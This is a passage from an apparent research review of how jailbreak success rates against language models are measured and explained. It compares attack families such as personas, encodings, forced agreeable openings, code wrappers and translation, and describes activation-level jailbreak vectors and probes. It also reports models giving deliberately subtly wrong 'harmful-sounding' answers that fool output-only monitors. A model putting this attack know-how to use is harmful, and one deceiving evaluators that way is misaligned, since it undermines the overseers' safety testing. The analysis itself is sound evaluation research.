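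Errors also depend on the kind of reply. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, asked three small language models for a yes-or-no verdict on replies that people had sorted into types. Gemma 4 12B counted 38% of generic refusals as successes and missed 30% of substantive harmful answers. Ministral 3 8B counted none of the generic refusals as successes but missed 82% of the substantive answers. When Davis and colleagues ran one attack against a single target model, the recorded success rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge model. They ran the attack separately for each judge and used the judge model within it, so some of that spread may come from differences in the attacks.

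Using several judges helps reveal such problems, though it doesn't settle which judge is right. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that success rates for the same models differed by about 30% between two recent judges, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual replies. Judges can also agree and still be wrong. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges almost always agreed with one another but disagreed with the human labels.

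When a judge is more accurate on some topics than others, its errors can look like a feature of the model. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at identifying explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A model might therefore appear more resistant to attacks on financial topics than on violent ones only because the judge misses more of the unsafe financial advice. A tester could easily mistake this difference for evidence that the model has separate safety mechanisms for the two topics.

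Judges need checking in each setting, and some pass. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a judge's safe-or-unsafe verdicts on replies in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi agreed with those of native speakers at 0.81 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each must measure the quantity it is supposed to (measurement validity). The authors liken an incoherent comparison to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

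Their main example is a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B. The study generated 392 replies to each request for its own attack and passed the most promising one to the judge, but generated only one reply for the established attack. A request that gets a harmful answer once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries, compared with 1% in a single try. The two rates measure different things, so the difference between them is no evidence that the new attack exploits a deeper weakness.

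Baselines can have the same flaw. Another study compared 17 kinds of jailbreak, allowing each about 50 tries per request, but sent the plain requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries too, with the model's replies set to be unusually random. Llama 2 7B then produced at least one successful reply for 83% of them, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the original study. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but anyone trying to explain how that jailbreak defeats refusal should first check how much of the success depends on the jailbreak.

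The success rate also depends on the choice of requests, because a model that answers a permitted request can raise the rate even though its refusal mechanism has not failed. The 160 "harmful" requests in the 17-jailbreak study included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which few would expect a model to refuse. Without a jailbreak, the requests had success rates of 31% to 52%, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven.

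In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed how much such choices can change a ranking. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests each time, and judged the results in three ways. The first was a phrase check that counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third, which had the strictest definition of success, was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

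| Attack | Phrase check | Trained classifier | Specificity judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less widely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase check and the classifier, but last under the specificity judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated the request as a translation exercise. The phrase check counted these replies as failures to refuse. It would likewise score model B above at 90% if none of its 60 confused replies contained an apology.

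The number and arrangement of tries also changed which attack scored higher. Under the specificity judge, an attack that rewrites the request beat nested fiction on Vicuna by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues gave fiction five replies per request instead of one, and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, fiction won by 66% to 16%. Because they changed the searches as well as the number of replies, extra tries may not explain the whole reversal.

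In the last experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used no jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 7B each of the 50 unchanged requests 100 times. A request counted as successful if the reply chosen for judging passed or, under the phrase check, if any of the 100 replies passed. The apparent success rate was 100% under the phrase check, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the specificity judge. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the replies that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent strings of words related to the request.

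Even the lower figures are notable, because the same model had scored 0% under all three procedures with one try per request. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the specificity judge against independent labels or repeat the whole experiment, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the definition of success alone doubles the rate from 50% to 100%, a difference much too large to ignore.

### Jailbreaks that spoil the answer

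A model that doesn't refuse may still give a bad answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a score that treats refusal and quality separately:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

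Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a compliant answer with no useful content. Nguyen and colleagues based their specificity judge on the same criteria.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks themselves make answers worse. With ordinary models, it would be hard to separate the effects of refusal from those of reduced ability, so the researchers ran two experiments that removed refusal as a factor. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety behaviour. In the other, they put harmless exam questions into the same jailbreak forms and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most often got past other models' refusals tended to lower answer quality the most.

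Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects such as school mathematics, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. They counted accuracy only among replies that were not refusals, which corresponds to conditioning on $N$ in the product above. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

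$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The loss of accuracy reached 92% for one attack and was almost zero for others. It had no clear relation to how often an attack got past refusal. In a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used mathematics problems reworded to sound dangerous, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

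Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about the same for larger and smaller Llama 3.1 models, but more recent evidence from stronger models suggests that the tax shrinks as capability grows. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of posing the questions under each jailbreak and kept the best result, so their figures describe what a persistent attacker could get rather than a typical reply.

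Much of the weaker models' loss came from failing to understand the requests. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and decoding success correlated with task success at 0.79. When a weak model has a low success rate for encoded requests, like the one in the MLCommons benchmark, the cause could therefore be either incomprehension or a safety mechanism. The low rate is better evidence of refusal or a filter if tests show that the model can read the code. As models improve, attacks that used to fail because the model couldn't understand them will start to succeed unless refusal improves too.

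A useless answer can also be a disguised refusal. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or harmless in practice. A judge who lacks the expertise to spot the errors records a success, although the model has in effect declined to help. Monitors that read only the output missed this behaviour, but simple probes on the models' activations detected it reliably. A tester who relied on the success rate would therefore misjudge the model's internal decision, and white-box access could correct the mistake.

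### Refusals by separate classifiers

Zhu and colleagues report that Anthropic protects Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with separate filters called Constitutional Classifiers. To see how these filters affect jailbreaks, the researchers applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests and had the current classifier score each request together with the model's reply. For most of the jailbreaks, the classifier blocked nearly every exchange.

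A tester using the protected product would record a success rate near zero for those jailbreaks, regardless of how the model itself responded. If a filter stopped the prompt, the model never processed the request, so the result gives no information about its activations. If a filter stopped a harmful answer, the model had already complied, even though the result looks like a refusal. If a classifier read the prompt and reply together, either could have triggered the block, so the tester cannot tell whether the model complied.

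Small success rates are especially hard to interpret for this reason. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of prompts and the model answers 40% of those usefully, for a success rate of 2%. A model with no filter that usefully answers 2% of prompts has the same rate, although its own refusals stop nearly all the attacks.

Dividing by the share of prompts that pass the filter does not fully solve the problem. The filter lets through the prompts it rates least harmful, and these may also be the ones the model is least likely to refuse. If so, the model will seem weaker behind the filter than it would if it received every prompt. Updating the filter also changes which prompts reach the model, so the model's apparent refusal rate can change even if its weights stay the same.

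Some interfaces label blocked exchanges, so testers can count them separately, as Artificial Analysis does. Without such labels, a tester with only black-box access often cannot correct for the filter.

### The minimum a rate must report

A success rate needs a clear definition before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about a model's internals. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating what counts as success, whether the percentage is of replies or of requests, how many tries each request got and when the attack stopped. They also recommend testing the plain requests with the same number of tries and the same settings as the attack. The requests should be ones a model is supposed to refuse.

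The judge's error rates have to come from human labels for the particular model and attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, because overall accuracy can hide the differences that matter. With $t$ and $f$ in hand, a tester can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the true rate:

$$s = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}$$

If a judge recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 10% of failures, a recorded rate of 24% corresponds to a true rate of 17.5%.

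Reports should also sort failed attacks into filter blocks, refusals, misunderstandings and useless answers, which would distinguish model A from model B. Where the source of a block is unknown, the report should attribute the result to the whole product.

Finally, the tester needs to control for comprehension. One method, suggested by the second experiment by Souly and colleagues, requires only black-box access. The tester puts harmless requests into the same altered form and measures how often the model answers them usefully. Model A would score 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 and model B would score 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Dividing each model's attack success rate by its control score gives 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30 for A and 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75 for B, which are the shares of understood requests that they fail to refuse. The calculation works only if the harmless requests are as easy to understand and answer as the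 harmful ones, if no filter interferes, and if the model doesn't refuse harmless requests because they look like jailbreaks.

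## Why some kinds of jailbreak work better than others

Some kinds of jailbreak work better than others even after a tester has accounted for filters, judges and comprehension. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the first influential explanation in *Jailbroken*. They studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were among the leading models of the time. They had only black-box access to these models, so they started from what was publicly known about safety training and asked how such training could go wrong.

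### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues called the first failure competing objectives. Training rewards a model for predicting text well, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak can make them conflict by adding an instruction that the model can't follow if it refuses. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its reply in an agreeable way. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation of that opening.

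The second failure, mismatched generalization, occurs because pre-training includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request written in a form in which it never learned to refuse requests. The standard example is a request in an unusual encoding, which the model understands and answers as it would any other request.

These explanations predict different patterns of success. If objectives compete, an attack can work without disguising the harmful request, and its success should depend heavily on the exact content of the added instruction. A similar instruction that a refusal could satisfy should have little effect. If generalization is mismatched, success should depend on the form of the request and on the model's abilities. The attack should fail against a model that cannot understand requests in that form, work against one that can, and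 stop working once developers train the model to refuse them.

To test this, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming and sent them in 30 different ways, one of which was the plain request. They sorted the replies by hand into refusals, answers on the harmful topic and unclear cases. These are some of the rates at which the models answered:

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
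|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 0% |
| With a demand for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| With a demand for a neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| With rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| With the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded, with an encoded reply | 34% | 38% |
| Inside a popular role-play persona | 75% | 0% |

The two pairs of instructions test the first prediction. GPT-4 answered eight of the 32 requests with the original rules about wording and none with the rules reversed, which is good evidence that the content of the rules mattered. The evidence from the opening words is weaker, because 22% and 6% of 32 requests are seven answers and two, and that gap could be chance.

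The encoding results seem to fit the second prediction only in part. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests and gave unclear replies to 91%. It could not follow a harmless request in the same encoding either, so its low rate came from not understanding the requests. GPT-4 could read the encoding and was much more vulnerable. But when only the request was encoded and the reply could be ordinary text, GPT-4 answered just 9%. If the unfamiliar form of the request were the whole explanation, that change should have made little difference. Wei and colleagues concluded that the beginning of the reply also affects whether the model refuses, as it does when a prompt demands an agreeable opening. Their main example of mismatched generalization therefore seems to depend partly on the mechanism they proposed for competing objectives.

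The role-play jailbreak worked on 0% of requests to Claude, while the same persona worked on 75% of those to GPT-4 and 97% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, but Claude also refused a harmless control request inside the role-play. It was apparently reacting to the form of the prompt, so we can't tell from the 0% whether it recognised the harm in the requests. The training did not carry over to other forms of prompt. For each of the 32 requests, at least one other method got an answer from Claude. Claude therefore seems to have had a separate mechanism for refusing role-play, in addition to whatever else it used to refuse.

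The earlier success rates predicted the results on new requests well. Wei and colleagues reran their three most successful attacks on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The persona worked on 86% of these requests with GPT-4 and still on none with Claude.

The theory is much less specific about what happens inside a model. An instruction to avoid long words counts as competing objectives, while a demand for an answer in a data format counts as mismatched generalization, although both only change the style of the reply. Each failure is also compatible with several internal mechanisms, because its definition doesn't specify whether the model registers the harm. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that without access to the models' internals, they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

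*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting, meaning that models learn little beyond the particular patterns they saw in training. It tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the reasoning that safety training did not cover the combination. However, the combination could also succeed if the model has a single shared gate. Two attacks that each lower the model's refusal signal by slightly less than is needed can together push it below the threshold, even if safety training covered every form involved.

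### Family rates in 2026

In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and structured wrappers succeeded more than twice as often as encoding and the other families of jailbreak. Maple and colleagues take this to mean that making a request seem legitimate, or giving the answer a structured format to fill, works better than changing how the request's text is written. If so, in Wei and colleagues' terms, competing objectives would now be the larger problem, and safety training would now cover unusual forms of text.

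Maple and colleagues are cautious about the second half of that interpretation, because some models may have failed to decode the prompts. Their eight models ranged from small ones that run on modest hardware to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If only some of them could read the encoding, an average over all eight describes neither those that could nor those that couldn't.

The judge's errors are another reason for caution. Maple and colleagues compared its labels with human labels for 859 replies and found that it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At these error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark replies even if all of them had been safe. Yet the average unsafe rate under attack was only 18.65%, and correcting it for judge error would give an impossible true rate of about −42%. The judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe replies in the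 benchmark than in the calibration sample, perhaps because the benchmark contained more easy refusals. We don't know how its errors were distributed across the attack families. Maple and colleagues note that replies in encoded, narrative or other unusual formats are especially hard to judge, and these formats are what distinguish the families.

In the same benchmark, the models' unsafe rates on plain requests varied widely by subject, from 1.6% for violent crime to 20.3% for sexual content, but under attack all eleven subjects fell between 14.8% and 22.7%. The jailbreaks might weaken a gate that all subjects share. But the rates would also converge if the judge wrongly flagged a certain share of replies on every subject, or if separate gates for different subjects all failed against the same attacks. Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks repackage requests so that models no longer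 recognise them. Success rates cannot confirm this explanation because it concerns the models' internals.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of measurements in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They had AI agents turn published descriptions of attacks into working code, then ran 30 attacks against ten models, with GPT-4o as the judge throughout. Averaged over the models, the attack families ranked in a similar order to the MLCommons results. Attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as code or a specification, succeeded 66.0% of the time, and those that used a story or a role succeeded 60.1% of the time. Simple rewording came last at 39.3%.

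These averages can be a poor guide to individual models. Formal structures worked 66% of the time on average and 65.2% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but only 2.1% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company. Fang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that commercial assistants have to be good at structured tasks and that this gives attackers more to exploit.

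The differences within a family are just as large. Fang and colleagues group together the attacks that disguise a request and have the model reconstruct it. Against GPT-5.1, this family averaged 26.0%, but one of its attacks succeeded 94% of the time and another never did. The attack that reached 94% never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, while a different member of the family succeeded 82% of the time. An attack's family is therefore a poor way to predict what it does inside either model. Some of the variation may also come from differences in effort, because each attack kept its own default settings. Some attacks make many attempts or revise the prompt after each reply, while others send a single prompt.

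### One vector against many jailbreaks

Success rates for jailbreak families would be easier to interpret if researchers knew whether different families do the same thing inside a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) looked for an effect common to different jailbreaks in four open-weight chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference. This average, called a jailbreak vector, represents how that type of jailbreak typically changes the activations.

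They then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted one of these vectors while the model processed the prompt and wrote its reply. They tested 13 vectors in Vicuna 13B, using 20 successful examples of each of the 13 jailbreak types for every vector. Twelve of the vectors reduced the success rate from 100% to below 4%, and the other reduced it to 13%. In Qwen1.5 14B, every vector reduced it to 0.5% or less.

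Any disturbance might have stopped some jailbreaks, so Ball and colleagues also subtracted a random vector of the same length. About 66% of the jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B still worked. When a jailbreak failed, subtracting the random vector sometimes produced broken text, while subtracting a jailbreak vector usually produced a direct refusal. When they instead added the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests, Vicuna 13B answered between 34% and 83% of the requests, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random one.

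A vector from a jailbreak based on competing objectives could block jailbreaks based on mismatched generalization, and vice versa, even though Wei and colleagues had proposed these as separate categories. Even a vector from meaningless adversarial suffixes blocked jailbreaks written in ordinary language. In the version published in March 2026, Ball and colleagues still conclude that different kinds of jailbreak may exploit a common internal mechanism.

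Ball and colleagues tested whether effective jailbreaks weaken the model's perception of harm. They computed a harmfulness direction and found that most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the signal along it, but the size of the drop did not match the success rates. The two types of jailbreak with the largest drops both bury the request among unrelated writing tasks, and they succeeded 79% and 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. In Qwen1.5 14B, a persona attack that succeeded on 97% of requests lowered the signal less than other attacks did.

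This comparison has two weaknesses. Ball and colleagues measured the drop only in successful jailbreaks, so for attacks with a low success rate they left out most attempts. They also measured it at the last tokens of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues later found that activations reflect whether the model will refuse more than whether the request is harmful. A second version of the direction, averaged over the whole instruction, gave similar but weaker results. The comparison is still a reason not to treat an attack's success rate as a measure of how thoroughly it hides harm from the model.

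### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They built a set of 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods and 300 harmful requests and ran it on five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. Some probes were linear, so they could only add up evidence along one direction, while others were small neural networks that could find more complicated patterns.

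When the test attempts came from the same methods as the training attempts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left one method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy usually fell below 70%, and for many methods it was worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, a model with little safety training, where probes did better on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt.

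However, a probe can also fail on a new attack because it has only learned how often each familiar method works. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%, so a probe could do well on familiar methods by recognising which one was used, without detecting anything that causes success. Such a probe would be useless for a method it had never seen, even if all the methods worked in the same way. Kirch and colleagues gave the probes equal numbers of successes and failures overall, but this removes the shortcut only if the numbers are also equal within each method.

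A further experiment suggests that the probes found patterns that affect refusal. Kirch and colleagues used the probes to steer the models' activations on 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Without steering, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Steering towards what a neural-network probe associated with jailbreak success raised compliance to 41.0%, and steering the other way lowered it to 4.8%. Linear probes had smaller effects, raising compliance to 27.8% and lowering it to 15.2%. Patterns learned from a mixture of jailbreaks therefore also influence how models respond to requests without one, which is hard to explain if every jailbreak method relied on its own mechanism.

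### How both results can be true

Ball and colleagues asked whether reversing the effect of one jailbreak is enough to restore refusal under another. Kirch and colleagues asked whether the signs of success in one set of jailbreaks also appear in another. If jailbreaks start from different features of the prompt but have one effect in common, reversing that effect can restore refusal even when the signs of success differ between sets.

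Suppose an imaginary model's activations have only three components. The first detects personas, the second detects encoded text, and the third is a refusal signal. The model refuses when the refusal signal is above 3. A persona jailbreak raises the first component by 3, and an encoded-text jailbreak raises the second by 3. Each also lowers the refusal signal by 3.

| Prompt | Persona | Encoding | Refusal signal | Outcome |
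|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| Persona jailbreak | 3 | 0 | 2 | Answers |
| Encoded jailbreak | 0 | 3 | 2 | Answers |
| Encoded jailbreak, persona vector subtracted | −3 | 3 | 5 | Refuses |

The persona vector is the difference between the first two rows, (3, 0, −3). Subtracting it from the encoded jailbreak brings the refusal signal back to 5, and the model refuses, even though the prompt contains no persona. The vector for the encoded jailbreak is (0, 3, −3), and its cosine similarity to the persona vector is 0.5. Ball and colleagues found similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 for most pairs of real jailbreak vectors.

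Suppose someone trains a probe on persona jailbreaks. The probe could learn to predict success from the refusal signal, which would also work for encoded prompts. It could do equally well on its training data by using the persona component, but it would then predict that every encoded jailbreak fails. An outside tester would see both kinds of jailbreak succeed at the same rate in this model, and could not tell that they start from different features or that one intervention would stop both.

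This reconciles the results but doesn't prove that real models work this way. The two teams had no models in common, and Ball and colleagues used older ones. Jailbreaks may have had more in common in those older models, and later safety training may have made models' weaknesses more specialised. Kirch and colleagues also point out that a universal feature might exist in a form too complicated for their probes to detect. Applying both methods to the same models and attacks would help decide between these possibilities.

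### Which signal a jailbreak weakens

If jailbreaks work in different ways, the differences should be visible inside the model. *HARC* compares three successful attacks: one gives the model a persona, one rewrites the request and one hides it in code. For each attack, it measures the harmfulness and refusal signals at the end of the prompt, in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B where the directions for the two signals are well separated.

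| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Stays high | Suppressed |
| Rewriting | Suppressed | Stays active |
| Code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Qwen-2.5-7B had a similar pattern. At least for the persona attack, these measurements conflict with Maple and colleagues' suggestion that models under attack no longer recognise the request as harmful. Role-play was the most successful family of attacks in their benchmark, and here a role-play attack worked on a model that still represented the request as harmful. The suggestion fits the other two attacks better.

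The rewriting attack is the most puzzling of the three because the model answered even though the refusal signal was active before it began its reply. If the signal at the end of the prompt decided whether the model refuses, the attack should have failed. The signal may represent only part of what leads to a refusal, or a later step may override it. The comparison includes only one attack from each family, so other personas or other ways of hiding a request in code could produce a different pattern.

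Once the models began to write, the harmfulness and refusal signals both rose under the persona and rewriting attacks, to about the level of an ordinary harmful answer. Under the code attack, they recovered only partly. The models evidently represented what they were writing as harmful but kept writing it. This suggests that a signal's timing matters as well as its strength, because a refusal signal that arrives after the model has begun to comply may be too late to change the outcome.

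In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced a single jailbreak that disguised a dangerous word, so that the model had to assemble it from parts. The model formed an internal representation of the dangerous subject only after it had written the word. It then started to give instructions, partly because it tends to finish a sentence in a grammatical and consistent way, and refused once it began a new sentence. The tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the study covers one prompt, but it shows how the reply developed step by step, which a success rate cannot. A judge who saw only the outcome would have to label the reply either a success or a refusal, although it contains both instructions and a refusal.

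The training method in *HARC* tied the model's harmfulness and refusal signals together, both at the end of the prompt and during the reply. After this training, the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama and 4.75 for Qwen. This would make sense if many attacks depend on one signal changing without the other. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, which may account for some of the improvement.

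### Reading a family's success rate

The success rate of a jailbreak family is more useful for predicting whether attacks will work than for explaining why they do, and predictions are most reliable for a particular attack against a particular model. The persona that Wei and colleagues tested performed much the same on hundreds of new requests, whereas Fang and colleagues found attacks in one family that succeeded 0% and 94% of the time against the same model. A red team that finds a successful attack therefore has good reason to expect it to work again, but much less reason to expect other attacks in the family to work.

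Large gaps between jailbreak families suggest that a model's safeguards respond to the form of a prompt as well as to the harm in the request. Claude v1.3 is the clearest case, but the evidence came mainly from the harmless request it refused, and the 0% rate alone would not have been enough to show this. For future versions of their benchmark, Maple and colleagues are considering separate tests for refusals triggered by signs of a jailbreak and refusals triggered by the harmful request.

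White-box studies show that a family of jailbreaks can succeed without hiding the harm from the model, and they give little support to the idea that the most successful family hides it best. Different forms of attack need not involve entirely separate safety mechanisms, since one vector could block jailbreaks that looked nothing alike. A safeguard that acts on the attacks' common effect may therefore work against attacks that nobody has tried yet, while a detector trained to recognise known jailbreaks may miss a new one, even if both attacks succeed equally often.

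## Whether two attacks that succeed on the same requests share a cause

Two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different requests, which a tester can check by running both on the same list. Suppose a role-play attack and an encoding attack both succeed on most of the fraud requests and fail on most of the weapons requests. They may defeat the same internal mechanism, but this pattern doesn't prove it. A tester needs only black-box access to find such a pattern, whereas Ball and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues needed activations to study whether jailbreaks work in the same way.

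### A measure of overlap

For each request, write 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Two attacks then give two lists of ones and zeros, and φ (phi) is the correlation between the lists. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if one attack's success tells us nothing about the other's, and −1 if each attack succeeds exactly where the other fails. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two success rates and $p_{12}$ the share of requests on which both attacks succeed. Then

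$$\varphi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

and rearranging gives the joint success rate:

$$p_{12} = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two attacks with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ are unrelated, both succeed on a fraction $p_1 p_2$ of requests, and any joint success above that is extra overlap. When each attack succeeds on half the requests, both succeed on 25% of them if the attacks are unrelated, and on 41% if the correlation φ between their successes is 0.64.

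φ can reach 1 only if the two success rates are equal. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of safety checks on the actions of AI agents, gives the maximum for $p_1 \le p_2$:

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

If two attacks succeed on 20% and 60% of requests, φ can be at most 0.41. It reaches that maximum when the stronger attack succeeds on every request that the weaker one does, which is the pattern a single shared gate would produce.

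### Request difficulty as a common cause

Suppose a model answers half of the requests with probability 0.9 under attack and the other half with probability 0.1. These probabilities are the same for attacks A and B, but for any given request, the success of one attack has no effect on the success of the other. On average, 100 requests give these results:

| Requests | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Neither succeeds |
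|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 40.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 hard | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| All 100 | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 |

Each attack succeeds on half the requests and both succeed on 41%, so the correlation φ is (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64. Yet φ is zero among the easy requests and among the hard ones. The overall correlation arises because when A succeeds, the request is more likely to be easy, which raises the chance that B succeeds from 50% to 82%. A request might be easy because it is barely harmful, because the model knows the subject well, or because the judge is lenient about it. None of these reasons requires A and B to defeat the same mechanism.

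Eckhardt and Lee (1985) described this effect for computer programs. Engineers had hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, so that one could cover for another. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 such versions on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation was that some inputs are harder than others for almost any programmer. In terms of attacks, if $\theta$ is the probability that a given request gets answered, and it is the same for both attacks, then

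$$p_{12} = \overline{\theta^2} = \bar\theta^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where the bar means an average over requests. In the example, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, which gives 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The more the requests differ in difficulty, the more the attacks overlap.

Some harmful requests are harder to get answered than others, and the hard ones are partly the same for different models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) applied the same 480 random alterations to spoken requests and defined a request's difficulty as the share of alterations that failed to get a harmful answer. The correlation in difficulty between two Gemini models ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, depending on the voice that read the requests. Both models come from Google, so similar training may explain some of this correlation.

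### Seven safeguards and a null

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to separate the effect of difficulty from that of shared weaknesses. They studied whether two safeguards fail together rather than whether two attacks succeed together, but the statistical problem is much the same.

The researchers tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B: a filter for improbable text, a check for odd tokens, a guard model trained to recognise harmful text, two probes on Vicuna's activations, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that sends altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the replies. For each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, a program searched for a jailbreak against each safeguard. The researchers repeated every search three times and distinguished three easily confused quantities.

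| Quantity | What the safeguards face | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability on the same requests | The same requests, but prompts adapted to each safeguard | φ of 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs without the guard model |
| Failure on the same prompts | Identical prompts | φ of 0.02 to 1.00 |
| Failure of the assembled system | An attack adapted to all of them together | 57% success against the six safeguards other than the guard model |

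None of these quantities determines the others. Two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same request even if each would block the prompt that defeats the other. When the researchers tested the six safeguards separately, 47% of requests got past all of them, compared with 57% when they attacked the whole system.

A φ of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards doesn't by itself show that they share weaknesses. As a check, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the safeguards and ran the same attack on Vicuna alone three times. Even with no safeguard weakness to share, the results of these runs correlated at 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564. The average, 0.620, is the null, and a pair of safeguards has to exceed it before their overlap suggests anything about them.

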